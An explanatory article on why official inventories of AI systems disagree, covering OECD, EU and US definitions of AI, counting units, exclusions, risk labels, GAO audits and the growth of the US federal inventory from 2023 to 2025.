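# Why official inventories of AI systems disagree about what counts

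## What an AI inventory is and what decides its total

An AI inventory is a list of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that a public body or company uses or plans to use. Some governments call theirs a register. Each entry usually gives a tool's name, the office responsible for it, its purpose and its stage, from planned to retired. Longer forms also cover data, risks and human review. Governments publish many of these lists, while banks and other firms mostly keep theirs for managers and supervisors.

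An inventory's total counts the entries filed so far, though people tend to read it as a measure of how much AI an organisation has. In December 2024 the US federal list for that year had 1,757 uses, as the trade news site FedScoop reported in *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024). By 23 January 2025 the total had reached 2,133 in the *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects the entries. The increase of 376 came entirely from late filings by four agencies, of which the Justice Department was by far the largest, and not from new uses of AI.

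The rules about what belongs on a list have a larger and longer-lasting effect on its total than late filing does, and they are easier to overlook. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a study of how organisations use AI, describes the US list as "close to a census", on the grounds that agencies have to report whatever AI they use. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and concluded that such lists are not censuses. Das and Guha have the stronger case, at least for the United States, where the rules exempt the whole Department of Defense and most research.

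### What the lists are for

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city AI registers on 28 September 2020. Helsinki listed five systems: four chatbots and a program that manages the city library's collection, according to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* (2020). Amsterdam listed three: automated parking control, a tool that analyses residents' reports of problems in public space, and an algorithm that estimates how likely a holiday let is to be illegal. The aim was public transparency. In the City of Amsterdam's white paper *Public AI Registers* (2020), officials from the two cities urged governments to disclose the purpose, data, risks and human oversight of all their algorithmic systems, so that residents could take part in decisions about them.

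The two cities started with eight systems, although they had more than thirty AI projects under way, according to DataEthics' *Building Trustworthy AI in Cities With Public AI Registers*. According to Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, the researchers Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen objected that the cities listed largely uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

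The US list began in the same year, mainly as a way for agencies to keep track of their AI tools so that they could review or retire them. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the US lists have changed, notes that a 2020 census found 157 uses of AI at 64 of the 142 federal agencies. In December 2020 President Trump signed *Executive Order 13960*, which required agencies to draw up an inventory every year. They had 120 days after completing it to plan how to bring each tool into line with the order's principles, or else retire it. They also had to share the list with other agencies and publish what they could.

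By 2024 the list was also used to identify the uses that needed extra safeguards. Agencies had to label any use that could affect people's rights or safety, and halt those that did not meet additional requirements by 1 December. FedScoop reported that 227 of the 1,757 uses in the first release carried the label.

People use AI inventories for different purposes, which call for lists of different lengths. An official looking for duplicate purchases needs a list of every tool, including meeting transcription software. A resident mostly wants to know about the few tools that affect her benefits or her parking fine. One published total cannot serve both well, and the rulebooks in later sections each suit one reader more than the other.

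### Algorithm, model, system and use case

Four words recur in these rulebooks, and officials often use them as if they were interchangeable.

An algorithm is any step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output. A formula for parking charges is an algorithm, even though it contains no AI. A city's list of algorithms can therefore be much longer than its list of AI systems. Amsterdam's list includes both. The launch notice from Amsterdam Smart City describes it as an overview of "artificial intelligence systems and algorithms".

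An AI model is the trained or mathematical component that does the calculating, and an AI system is the working software that includes it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose precise definitions for neural networks, the layered calculations behind today's chatbots. The model consists of its architecture (the arrangement of the calculations) and its parameters (the numbers set by training). The system consists of the model plus everything else, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. GPT-3.5 was a model, and ChatGPT, which ran on it, was a system. Regulators have given more attention to the word "system" than to "model". Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of a system or a near-synonym and 43 of a model.

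A use case is a specific purpose for which an organisation uses AI, and one system can have several. Each entry in the US list stands for a use case. The Justice Department has two entries titled "Thomson Reuters CLEAR", a commercial product for searching records, one from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and the other from the US National Central Bureau. Das and colleagues found the pair while trying to match entries from year to year. A reader who took each entry for a separate product would count CLEAR twice.

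### Four decisions behind every total

Whoever writes the rules for an inventory has to set the definition of AI, the counting unit, the scope exclusions and the risk threshold. An invented example shows how much each one matters. Suppose a city's housing, childcare and unemployment offices all use the same fraud score, a number from 0 to 100 that estimates how likely a benefit claim is to be false.

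The definition of AI determines whether the score belongs on the list. Many rulebooks would leave it off if an experienced caseworker chose how many points each warning sign should carry, but most would include it if a program calculated the points from old cases, even though staff might see the same screen.

If the score qualifies, how much it adds to the total depends on the counting unit, which is what one entry stands for. The city can truthfully report one model, two systems or three use cases. There are two systems because housing and childcare share a case-handling program and unemployment has its own, and there are three use cases because each office has one.

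A scope exclusion is a rule that keeps a whole class of AI off the list. The 2020 executive order excluded several classes, including research and development, defence and national security systems, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. If the inventory lists use cases and the childcare office is still only testing the score, a research exclusion may remove its entry and leave two entries.

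A risk threshold separates the uses that matter most from the rest. The unemployment office stops payments when the score is high, while the housing office uses the score only to decide which file to open first. A list limited to tools that strongly influence decisions about people might include only the unemployment tool. But a threshold does not always shorten the list. In the US inventory, a use below the threshold is still listed, and its label determines which questions the agency has to answer about it, as Das and colleagues show. Two inventories with the same total can therefore contain very different amounts of information.

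So the same score can produce anywhere from zero to three entries without anyone miscounting. In a Dutch study quoted by Peljto and colleagues, Nieuwenhuizen calls the unit of disclosure "inherently a political choice". The exclusions and the threshold could fairly be called political choices too, since the body that fills in a register is typically also the one that uses the tools.

### The OECD definition

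The most influential definition of AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its members adopted the definition in May 2019 as part of a set of AI principles and revised it in November 2023. The revised version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs may be decisions, recommendations, predictions or content, and they can affect either physical or virtual surroundings. Under this definition, AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt once in use.

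The OECD gave a reason for each change:

| Element | 2019 | 2023 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Defined by humans | Explicit or implicit | A language model acquires objectives in training that no programmer wrote down |
| Route to the output | The system "makes" predictions and decisions | The system "infers" from input how to generate outputs | Input, including rules and data, plays a central role |
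| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Content as well | Generative AI produces text, images and video |
| Surroundings | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual | Virtual environments are real too |
| Behaviour in use | Levels of autonomy | Autonomy and adaptiveness | Some systems go on changing after release |

Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act uses the OECD's 2023 wording almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues trace most other official definitions to the OECD as well, and report that the international standards body ISO and the US standards agency NIST used its principles as a reference point. The American and European lists had different starting definitions because the 2020 executive order on the US federal inventory used section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 as its reference point.

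OECD's *What is AI?* (2024) describes the organization's definition of AI as inclusive, covering systems from simple to complex. The OECD did not write the definition to serve as a legal boundary, and the post advises that anyone who applies it in practice may need extra criteria to narrow it. The post also describes a continuum between AI and other software, with "no clear red line" between them. It gives the example of optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text and which many people once considered AI but most no longer do. Officials compiling an inventory still have to decide whether each system counts as AI.

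### The trouble with "infers"

Most of the disputes are about the phrase "infers how to generate outputs". The other parts of the definition exclude very little, since ordinary software also has objectives and produces outputs that affect the world. Whether a system counts therefore depends almost entirely on whether it infers, and inference has several meanings. In statistics, it means drawing conclusions about a population from a sample. Poretschkin (2026) points out in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* that in machine learning it means running a finished model on a new case.

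The OECD has explained in two ways what it means for a system to infer how to generate outputs. When it announced its revised definition, it said a system does this when it takes in input and computes an output using one or more models. Read literally, that would cover much ordinary software, perhaps even a payroll program if someone called its formulas a model. The OECD's explanatory memorandum of March 2024 said the phrase should also refer to the building phase, when a model is derived from inputs or data. The building phase is the more useful test because it depends on where the system's logic came from, but the official must then know how a tool was made, and an office that bought it from a supplier may not know.

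A few techniques sit near the line and come up in every rulebook.

The simplest systems follow hand-written rules, such as "If the rent exceeds the declared income, send the file to a caseworker." A person writes every step from input to output, and none of it is derived from data. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that rely only on such rules.

Linear regression predicts a number by adding weighted factors to a constant: y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. An analyst picks the factors, such as the size of a claim and the number of people in the household, and a computer finds the weights that best fit past cases. Logistic regression predicts a probability by computing the same kind of sum, z, and converting it to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A sum of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 becomes about 0.88. Both methods are hard to classify because a person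 chooses the form of the equation but a computer fits its weights to data. Statisticians used them long before the term "machine learning" was in use, and machine learning courses now teach them early on.

Expert systems also run on rules that people wrote, often hundreds of them taken from specialists, but they add a reasoning program that chains the rules together and can reach conclusions nobody wrote down. The OECD counts such knowledge-based systems as AI and compares them to Deep Blue, the chess computer. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules for legal moves, and its good moves came largely from its capacity to reason ahead. Lawyers and programmers have read the European definition differently. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) concludes that a logic-based program that decides asylum cases from human-defined rules is not AI, because it does not infer *how* to decide. The European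 Commission's guidelines of February 2025, however, include expert systems in the definition but exclude linear and logistic regression, as Peljto and colleagues report. The guidelines are not binding, and Poretschkin finds their passage on regression confusing enough to support the opposite reading.

Machine learning covers methods that improve at a task through exposure to data. A decision tree, for example, learns a series of yes-or-no questions that split past cases as cleanly as possible. A neural network goes further and also learns which features of the raw input to pay attention to. Poretschkin arranges the learning methods and hand-written rules on a ladder according to how much the data decide:

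| Level | What the data decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed equation | Linear and logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several prepared options to use | Regression with automatic choice of factors |
| 3 | The structure of the decision itself | Decision trees |
| 4 | The features as well as the structure | Neural networks |

According to Poretschkin's analysis, the AI Act covers levels 3 and 4 but not level 0. Whether it covers levels 1 and 2, where many banks and agencies work, remains unsettled.

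An experiment with credit scores shows how fine the distinction can get. Poretschkin built two scorecards from the same public data on 150,000 borrowers. Each is a printed table that awards or deducts points for facts such as monthly income and late payments. For the first card, a decision-tree program set the boundaries between income brackets, and an automatic procedure selected which facts to include. For the second, people did both by hand. Logistic regression then set the points on both cards. An applicant with no payments 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points on either card, and an applicant with one gets minus 13 on the first and minus 14 on the second. The cards were about equally good at distinguishing future defaulters from other borrowers, scoring 0.852 and 0.850 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

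The first card is at level 3 and the second at level 1, so a lender could have to treat the first as AI but be free to leave the second off its list. This result depends on Poretschkin's own rule, which is not in the Act, that a system takes the level of its most data-driven part. If only the final regression counted, both cards would be at level 2 or below. The classification can also change during development. If an analyst merges two of the tree's brackets, the first card stays at level 3, but if she discards the tree's brackets and draws her own, the tree no longer counts towards the card's level.

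## The US federal inventory: its rules and its changing total

The US federal inventory grew from 710 entries for 2023 to 3,611 for 2025, while its legal definition of AI stayed the same. Some of the growth reflects new uses of AI. Much of the rest came from changes in OMB's rules on what agencies must list, and from agencies that filed for the first time.

### The legal basis

Executive Order 13960 started the inventory in 2020, and Congress wrote it into law with the Advancing American AI Act of 23 December 2022. The Act, whose text appears in a note to the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director*, obliges OMB's director to require every agency head to keep an inventory of current and planned AI use cases. As under the order, agencies must share and publish their inventories where they can. The Act exempts the Department of Defense from the inventory requirement and does not apply to the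 intelligence agencies at all.

The Act covers independent regulatory agencies, which the order left out. Congress gave OMB 60 days to impose the duty and told it to keep the duty in force for five years after that, which works out to about February 2028. Unless Congress renews the duty, the inventory will then depend on executive policy, which a president can change without Congress.

OMB sets the rules for the inventory. Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), numbered M-25-21, replaced a Biden administration memorandum in April 2025. President Trump had already revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but his officials kept the inventory, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The memorandum requires agencies to inventory their use cases at least once a year,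 send the list to OMB and post a public version. OMB sets the exact scope in separate instructions, so it can lengthen or shorten the list without a new law.

### What counts as AI

The statutory definition is in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) reproduces it in full. It covers five overlapping kinds of AI:

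- a system that works in changing, unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that learns from data and gets better
- a system that handles tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, communication or physical action
- a system designed to think or act like a human, such as a neural network
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, that approximates a cognitive task
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a robot or software agent that plans and acts to reach a goal

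An official relying only on these lines could include a lot of ordinary software, since even a spelling checker does something that once took human cognition. The memorandum therefore adds four points of "technical context". Two of them are largely undisputed. Machine learning and generative AI count, and human oversight does not affect whether a system counts.

The other two points decide the hard cases. The first excludes robotic process automation (software that clicks through forms as a clerk would), other systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and systems that learn only by repeating an observed practice exactly. Under the second, "no system should be considered too simple to qualify as covered AI", so a small number of parameters, a basic type of model or a small set of training data is no reason to leave a system out of the inventory.

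Under these points, regression clearly counts as AI. A program fits the weights to data, so a human did not define all the rules, and the simplicity of the equation does not matter. Both of Poretschkin's credit scorecards would count if a federal agency used them, including the one with brackets that people drew by hand. An expert system seems not to count, because people wrote all its rules, although an official could argue for including it based on the statute's words about reasoning. The European Commission's guidelines take the opposite position on both techniques.

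OMB's 2024 guidance contains the same four points in the same words, so a change in the definition cannot explain why the total rose between 2024 and 2025.

Agencies sometimes mix the definition of AI with the unit being counted. The Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) defines an AI use case as a scenario, then gives the five statutory kinds of AI as examples of use cases. Four of the five are systems and one is a set of techniques. A reader of that page could reasonably enter a system once, even if it served three purposes.

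### Which uses agencies must list

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which contains the instructions for the latest count, defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. OMB does not say how specific a scenario has to be. If a chatbot answers questions about both loans and grants, one agency could enter it once and another could enter it twice, and both would be following the guidance.

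Agencies must list AI uses at any of four stages: pre-deployment (development and purchase), pilot (a limited trial), deployed (supporting the agency's actual work), and retired (reported the year before and since dropped). A retired use stays on the list for one more year, after which the agency may remove it. The 2024 guidance required agencies to keep retired uses from all earlier inventories, so the newer rule makes the list slightly shorter.

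The total therefore includes tools that are not yet in use or have been retired. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial rebuild of OMB's 2025 file, lists 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed uses and 314 retired ones, which leaves 338 entries without a stage. Depending on how many of those 338 were running, between 29% and 38% of the 3,611 entries were in regular operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that 1,818 were "deployed or piloted". That figure seems to include the 338, because it equals the total minus the pre-deployment and retired entries.

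OMB tells agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when they are unsure whether to report a use. Agencies must list AI that sits inside other software, and AI that a contractor built or bought for them. The 2024 guidance gave the same instructions. OMB also reviews submissions with the agencies, and its comments can lead them to list more uses even when the written rule stays the same.

The most important change for 2025 concerned research. In 2024 OMB excluded research and development, including work that devises new applications from existing knowledge. Agencies still had to list a research project if it already controlled or significantly influenced decisions about individuals, or if it had an approved agreement to move into the agency's operations.

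For 2025 OMB kept both exceptions but narrowed the exclusion to basic research, which is done without a specific application in view, and applied research, which is directed toward a specific practical aim. It also added a third exception for research meant to develop particular AI applications for agency use. For example, an agency training a model to find cracks in its own pipelines could leave it off the inventory in 2024 until someone approved its move into operations, but in 2025 the agency had to list it from the start. The line is still hard to draw because applied research also has a practical aim, so officials must judge whether that aim is a tool for their own agency or knowledge that anyone could use.

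The other main exclusion is for national security. Agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, and neither the intelligence agencies nor the Department of Defense submits an inventory. OMB asked for aggregate figures for Defense in 2024, but its 2025 guidance does not. According to Brookings, the inventory also omits AI that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, deployed across agencies.

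Whether M-25-21 covers an AI tool can depend on how an agency uses it. The memo does not apply when investigators test a company's AI product to see whether the product itself breaks the law, but it does apply when they use that product to investigate someone else.

### What agencies may withhold from the public

Each agency files a list of its AI uses with OMB and publishes a version of it. The agency may leave a use out of the public version if disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy, for example if a Freedom of Information Act exemption applies. If only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest. Under OMB's rules, an agency may not withhold a use on the grounds that the public never deals with the tool, or that disclosure would reveal inefficiency or lawbreaking or cause embarrassment.

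The public total can therefore be lower than OMB's total. A few of the withheld uses still have public entries. AI Analytics found 24 entries for which an agency had declined to give details, 15 of them from NASA. Uses that an agency removed completely have no entry, so they can't be counted from the public inventory.

### Consolidated reporting

OMB decided that it was impracticable for agencies to report every instance of commercial AI separately. Under consolidated reporting, an agency can report a common task once, however many of its offices use AI for it. The 2025 list has 20 such tasks. Many are ordinary office work, such as scheduling and transcribing meetings, sorting email, tracking time, drafting and polishing documents, summarising long reports, making charts, editing images and managing social media posts. The list also covers word-processor assistants, news feeds, help-desk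 tickets, travel routes and bookings, stock-taking in a storage room and unlocking a phone by face. The three less routine tasks are writing computer code, searching the agency's own information and managing cybersecurity controls.

OMB went beyond the statute's definition of an AI system by including word-processor tools and route planning among the 20 tasks. Like the 2020 order, that definition excludes common commercial products such as word processors, and it also lists map navigation as an exclusion. But the Act's inventory clause refers to use cases rather than systems, and OMB concluded that agencies could not omit everyday uses entirely.

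Answers about the 20 tasks go into a separate file and do not count toward the 3,611. If forty offices draft memos with the same chatbot, their agency reports this once in that file. If one more office uses the chatbot to assess benefit applications, and its staff rely mainly on that assessment, the use is "high-impact", OMB's label for AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. High-impact uses always need their own entry.

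In 2024, the main list included everyday tasks. Das and colleagues explain that each entry that year included a question about whether the use was one of 19 common commercial tasks. Moving such uses to a separate file should have reduced the 2025 total, but it rose.

The separate file shows how widespread these tools are, but little else. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in it named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. They also found that agencies did not have to describe the data these uses involved or who oversaw them. About 87% of agencies reported summarising long reports with commercial AI, compared with 39% a year earlier. Part of that increase probably comes from the format, because a single yes now covers a whole agency. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.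 A deployment on that scale can leave the main total unchanged. Licence counts would be a better measure, and the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes estimates in its separate file.

An agency can still give an everyday tool its own entry, and some seem to have done so. In *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, the news site Government Executive counted 102 use cases that ran on a version of Copilot. Two agencies that use the same software can therefore add different numbers of entries to the total.

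### Four totals and two growth rates

The official count starts in 2023 in the files that Das and colleagues analysed. The 157 uses from 2020 come from a census, not from agency filings under OMB's rules, so the difference between 157 and 710 does not measure growth.

| Count | Entries | Agencies | Questions on the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 census | 157 | 64 | – |
| 2023 inventory | 710 | 21 | 10 |
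| 2024, first release | 1,757 | 37 | – |
| 2024, updated | 2,133 | – | 62 |
| 2025 inventory | 3,611 | 41 | 36 |

When OMB published the 2025 file in April 2026, Government Executive reported a 105% increase over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported an increase of nearly 70%. Both used the 2025 total of 3,611, but Government Executive compared it with the first 2024 total of 1,757 and FedScoop with the updated total of 2,133.

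The lower growth rate is the fairer one. The government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) describes the first 2024 file as current as of 16 December 2024, which was the deadline for agencies to file. The file therefore missed the late filings that the updated total includes. The 2025 file had more time to include late filings. After a government shutdown delayed the schedule, agencies had until 28 January 2026 to publish, and OMB last updated the combined file eleven weeks later, on 14 April. Comparing the 2025 file with the first 2024 file counts the late filings from 2024 as growth in 2025.

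Sources also differ on how many agencies contributed to the 2025 total. Brookings and AI Analytics both count 41, the 2025 file of everyday tasks covers 45, and Government Executive reported 56 "submitting agencies". The 41 are agencies with entries in the main list, so at least four of the 45 must have reported only everyday AI. Government Executive does not explain the 56, but it may include agencies that notified OMB that they use no AI, as the guidance requires.

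### NASA and the Energy Department

NASA reported 18 uses for 2024 and 425 for 2025, which moved it from near the bottom of the list of agencies to second place. Its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that NASA's strategy and use of AI had not changed much. She attributed the rise to new reporting requirements and feedback on the 2024 submission. She also said that the 2025 inventory included research and development uses that NASA had not reported before, which fits the narrower research exclusion.

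The 18 was the odd figure. According to GAO, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, NASA was one of the two agencies with the most AI uses in fiscal 2022. Another GAO report gives agency totals for 2023 and 2024, and news coverage of OMB's file supplies those for 2025:

| Agency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 33 | 18 | 425 |
| Energy | 178 | 79 | 340 |
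| Health and Human Services | 157 | 271 | 447 |
| Veterans Affairs | 40 | 229 | 367 |
| All agencies | 710 | 2,133 | 3,611 |

FedScoop reports that the Department of Energy attributed its inventory's growth in 2023 to a clarification of what counted as research and development. The inventory then shrank by more than half in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. The department's explanation covers only the 2023 rise, so the cause of the later changes is less certain than in NASA's case. But like NASA, the department does a great deal of research, and its total fell and rose in the same years.

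NASA accounts for 407 of the 1,478 entries that the government added between the updated 2024 list and the 2025 list. Without NASA, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%. Without NASA and the Energy Department, it rose from 2,036 to 2,846, or about 40%. Excluding Energy probably leaves out some real growth, since the department may well have started new projects. Still, these two agencies, which both do a lot of research, account for 45% of the increase.

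NASA's return to full reporting also changed what the list seems to show about the government's priorities. Science became the most common category in 2025, with 758 entries to 424 for administrative work, a lead FedScoop attributes to NASA. A reader who saw only these totals might conclude that agencies had turned to AI for science that year.

Some of the remaining 40% is surely new use. Health and Human Services added 176 entries and Veterans Affairs 138, and 26 agencies reported more uses than the year before. Brookings credits both real expansion and clearer guidance. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the increase was probably due to better reporting, new use and NASA.

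Comparing the lists entry by entry would help separate the two causes, but the public 2024 file has no identifier column, and 704 entries in the 2025 file lack an identifier. OMB forbids agencies to reuse retired identifiers but lets them delete the column from the version they publish. Das and colleagues had to match entries by title and description, checking doubtful pairs by hand, and linked 1,332 uses across the two years.

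That leaves 801 entries from 2024 with no match in 2025, and 2,279 entries from 2025 with no match in 2024. Agencies were supposed to keep dropped uses on the list for a year, marked as retired, so many of the 801 probably continued under another name, merged with other entries or moved to the file of everyday tasks. Others may have been left out by mistake. For the same reason, Das and colleagues do not treat the 2,279 as new uses.

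## Checking the US federal list: audits and relabelled systems

Auditors compared the first federal AI lists with the reporting instructions and found that only five of 20 agencies had given complete information. Researchers later followed individual uses from the 2024 list to the 2025 list. They found that agencies had moved about one in six of the riskiest uses out of the category that requires safeguards, and had seldom given a specific reason.

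### GAO's audit of the first lists

The most thorough early check was GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which covered 23 of the 24 major federal agencies. It left out the Department of Defense, whose AI use had been the subject of recent GAO reports. The auditors compared the inventories that agencies had sent to OMB for fiscal 2022 with the instructions the agencies had received. They also looked for duplicates and missing data, and asked officials to explain the results.

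Twenty agencies reported 1,241 uses. The other three, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Small Business Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said they had none. Almost half of the 1,241 were only planned, and about 200 were in use. Agencies had cleared 888 for publication. GAO treated the other 353 as undisclosed because the agency had either said it could not release them or not answered the question.

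Five agencies gave complete information for every use: the Justice and Education departments, the Social Security Administration, the National Science Foundation and the government's personnel office. GAO found these faults in the other 15 inventories:

| Fault | Agencies | Entries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Required details missing, such as the stage or the responsible office | 13 | 346 had no life-cycle stage |
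| A stage that was not among the permitted answers | 9 | 151 |
| Research and development that the rules excluded | 9 | 277 |
| Duplicates | 4 | 8 had matching names and summaries |
| Tools that were not AI | 2 | 15 at the State Department, others at Homeland Security |

Some of these faults came from the form. Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as the stage of one use because, its officials said, none of the options fitted and the form had no "other". The US Agency for International Development attributed its research entries to staff mistakes. The State Department had listed its research projects deliberately, because it expected them to move into use.

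The State Department told GAO that it had removed 15 uses from its list after deciding that they were not AI. Homeland Security had also listed uses that it later decided were not AI. GAO did not test all 1,241 uses against its own definition, so these are only the errors that the agencies caught themselves. The research entries inflated the total far more, since without them it would have been 964.

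The audit also affects how much the list seems to have grown since 2023, when the count was at a low point. The 2023 inventory had 710 entries, but agencies had reported 1,241 uses to OMB the year before and cleared 888 of them for publication. NASA's count fell from 390 to 33, so its rise to 425 in 2025 brought it back to roughly where it had started.

GAO told the 15 agencies to correct their inventories. Homeland Security sent its 2023 list as evidence that it had done so, but GAO found gaps remained.

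### AI that never reached a list

GAO's method could find faults in the entries an agency had filed, but not AI that the agency had left out. In 2022, a Stanford team had already checked whether the lists were public. It found that roughly half or more of federal agencies had not published one, according to Das and colleagues' review of earlier research on the inventory. GAO counted 20 lists from 23 agencies, a much higher share, partly because it looked only at major agencies and counted the lists they had sent to OMB. Later, when agencies wrote plans for complying with OMB's 2024 memorandum, nearly half did not explain how they would make their inventories comprehensive.

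The Small Business Administration is an example of an agency that reported no AI. It published its first inventory in March 2026, two months after the deadline. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, then found that the list omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans. In January, the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the data-analysis company Palantir for what contracting documents called a fraud prevention pilot.

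The inspector general considered the pilot "high-impact", the label for uses that require safeguards. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which included creating a process to collect information on every AI use across its offices and improving how it identifies high-impact uses.

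### GAO's count of generative AI

GAO examined the inventories again in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this time to study generative AI. The 11 agencies it covered reported 571 AI uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Generative uses rose from 32 to 282. GAO asked the agencies to confirm which uses were generative because the 2024 form had no question about technique.

Generative AI therefore accounts for 250 of the 539 added uses, a little under half. Of the 282 generative AI uses, agencies had only identified a need for 84 and were buying or building another 75. The remaining 123 were in testing, in operation or retired.

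Officials at the Energy Department and NASA told GAO that their totals fell in 2024 because that year's instructions clarified what counted as research and development. The total for the other nine agencies nearly tripled, from 360 to 1,013. The drops at Energy and NASA hid much of that growth in the combined total.

### From "rights-impacting" to "high-impact"

Agencies themselves assign the label that determines how much they must explain about a use, and the rules for that label changed in 2025.

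Under OMB's 2024 memorandum, agencies marked uses as "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting", both or neither. According to the law and policy site Just Security, they had to adopt safeguards for any use that affected rights or safety and explain its risks, including the risk of unequal outcomes. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler call such memoranda "intermediate instruments" because they turn the broad principles of executive orders into requirements specific enough for agencies to act on. Friedler and Selbst (2025) argue that few people recognise how important this role is.

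The Trump administration's memorandum of April 2025 merged the two categories into one, "high-impact". Agencies must test a high-impact use before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train its operators, build in fail-safes, offer people a way to appeal and collect feedback from users. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or safely discontinue the use. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement based on a written risk assessment, but must tell OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

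The 2025 form offered three labels: "high-impact", "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", and "not high-impact". Agencies had to answer the questions about testing, monitoring, training and appeals only for deployed high-impact uses. They had to justify the middle label in writing, but they could choose "not high-impact" without giving a reason.

About 12% of the 2025 entries were high-impact, according to FedScoop, while roughly 16% of the 2024 entries were rights- or safety-impacting. The number of such uses still rose, from about 340 to about 430, because the whole list grew. Part of the fall in the share comes from NASA, whose list grew a lot but includes only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be nearly 14%.

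### The "principal basis" test

A use is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A fraud score that automatically stops a benefit payment clearly meets this test. If a caseworker considers the score with pay slips and an interview note before deciding, her agency can argue that the score is only one factor, even if she follows it nearly every time.

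Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this was "extremely narrow as a definition" and that many agencies had used it to explain why a use they had presumed to be high-impact was not. Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, objected that the test does not suit the way agencies use AI, because high-impact systems usually inform a person's decision and it "can be really hard to tell" whether the system's output was the principal basis for it. She thought the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

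Friedler's question would be easier to answer, but it would cover many more tools. A search program that finds an applicant's file is also part of the process, and few people would want an appeals procedure for it. The choice is between a narrow test that depends on how officials describe their own judgment and a wide one that would impose the same safeguards on minor tools.

The present test is awkward to apply to tools that sort cases. The Social Security Administration has a model that identifies disability claims very likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them quickly. Officials still make every decision, but the model largely determines who gets an early answer, and a claimant who waits months longer might regard that as a significant effect. Das and colleagues found that agencies classified almost half of these tools as high-impact.

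According to Das and colleagues, the 2024 memorandum already used the phrase "principal basis" in defining rights- and safety-impacting AI, and the new category covers the same kinds of effects. FedScoop, however, described both the criteria and the names as having changed. If Das and colleagues are right, agencies that changed a label in 2025 were mostly interpreting an old test differently, and the wording alone cannot explain the new labels.

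Agencies have given several reasons for using the "high-impact" label sparingly. NASA's spokeswoman told FedScoop that strict safety standards for human spaceflight keep most of the agency's AI in research. NASA had identified three uses as potentially high-impact but decided, after assessing them, that they did not meet the criteria.

FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued advice on hiring across the government, saying that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. Homeland Security had labelled a similar program, which helped screen résumés for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), as high-impact. The two positions are compatible if screening someone out counts as a decision and supporting an evaluator does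 not, but in a busy hiring office those may be the same step.

### Following one use from year to year

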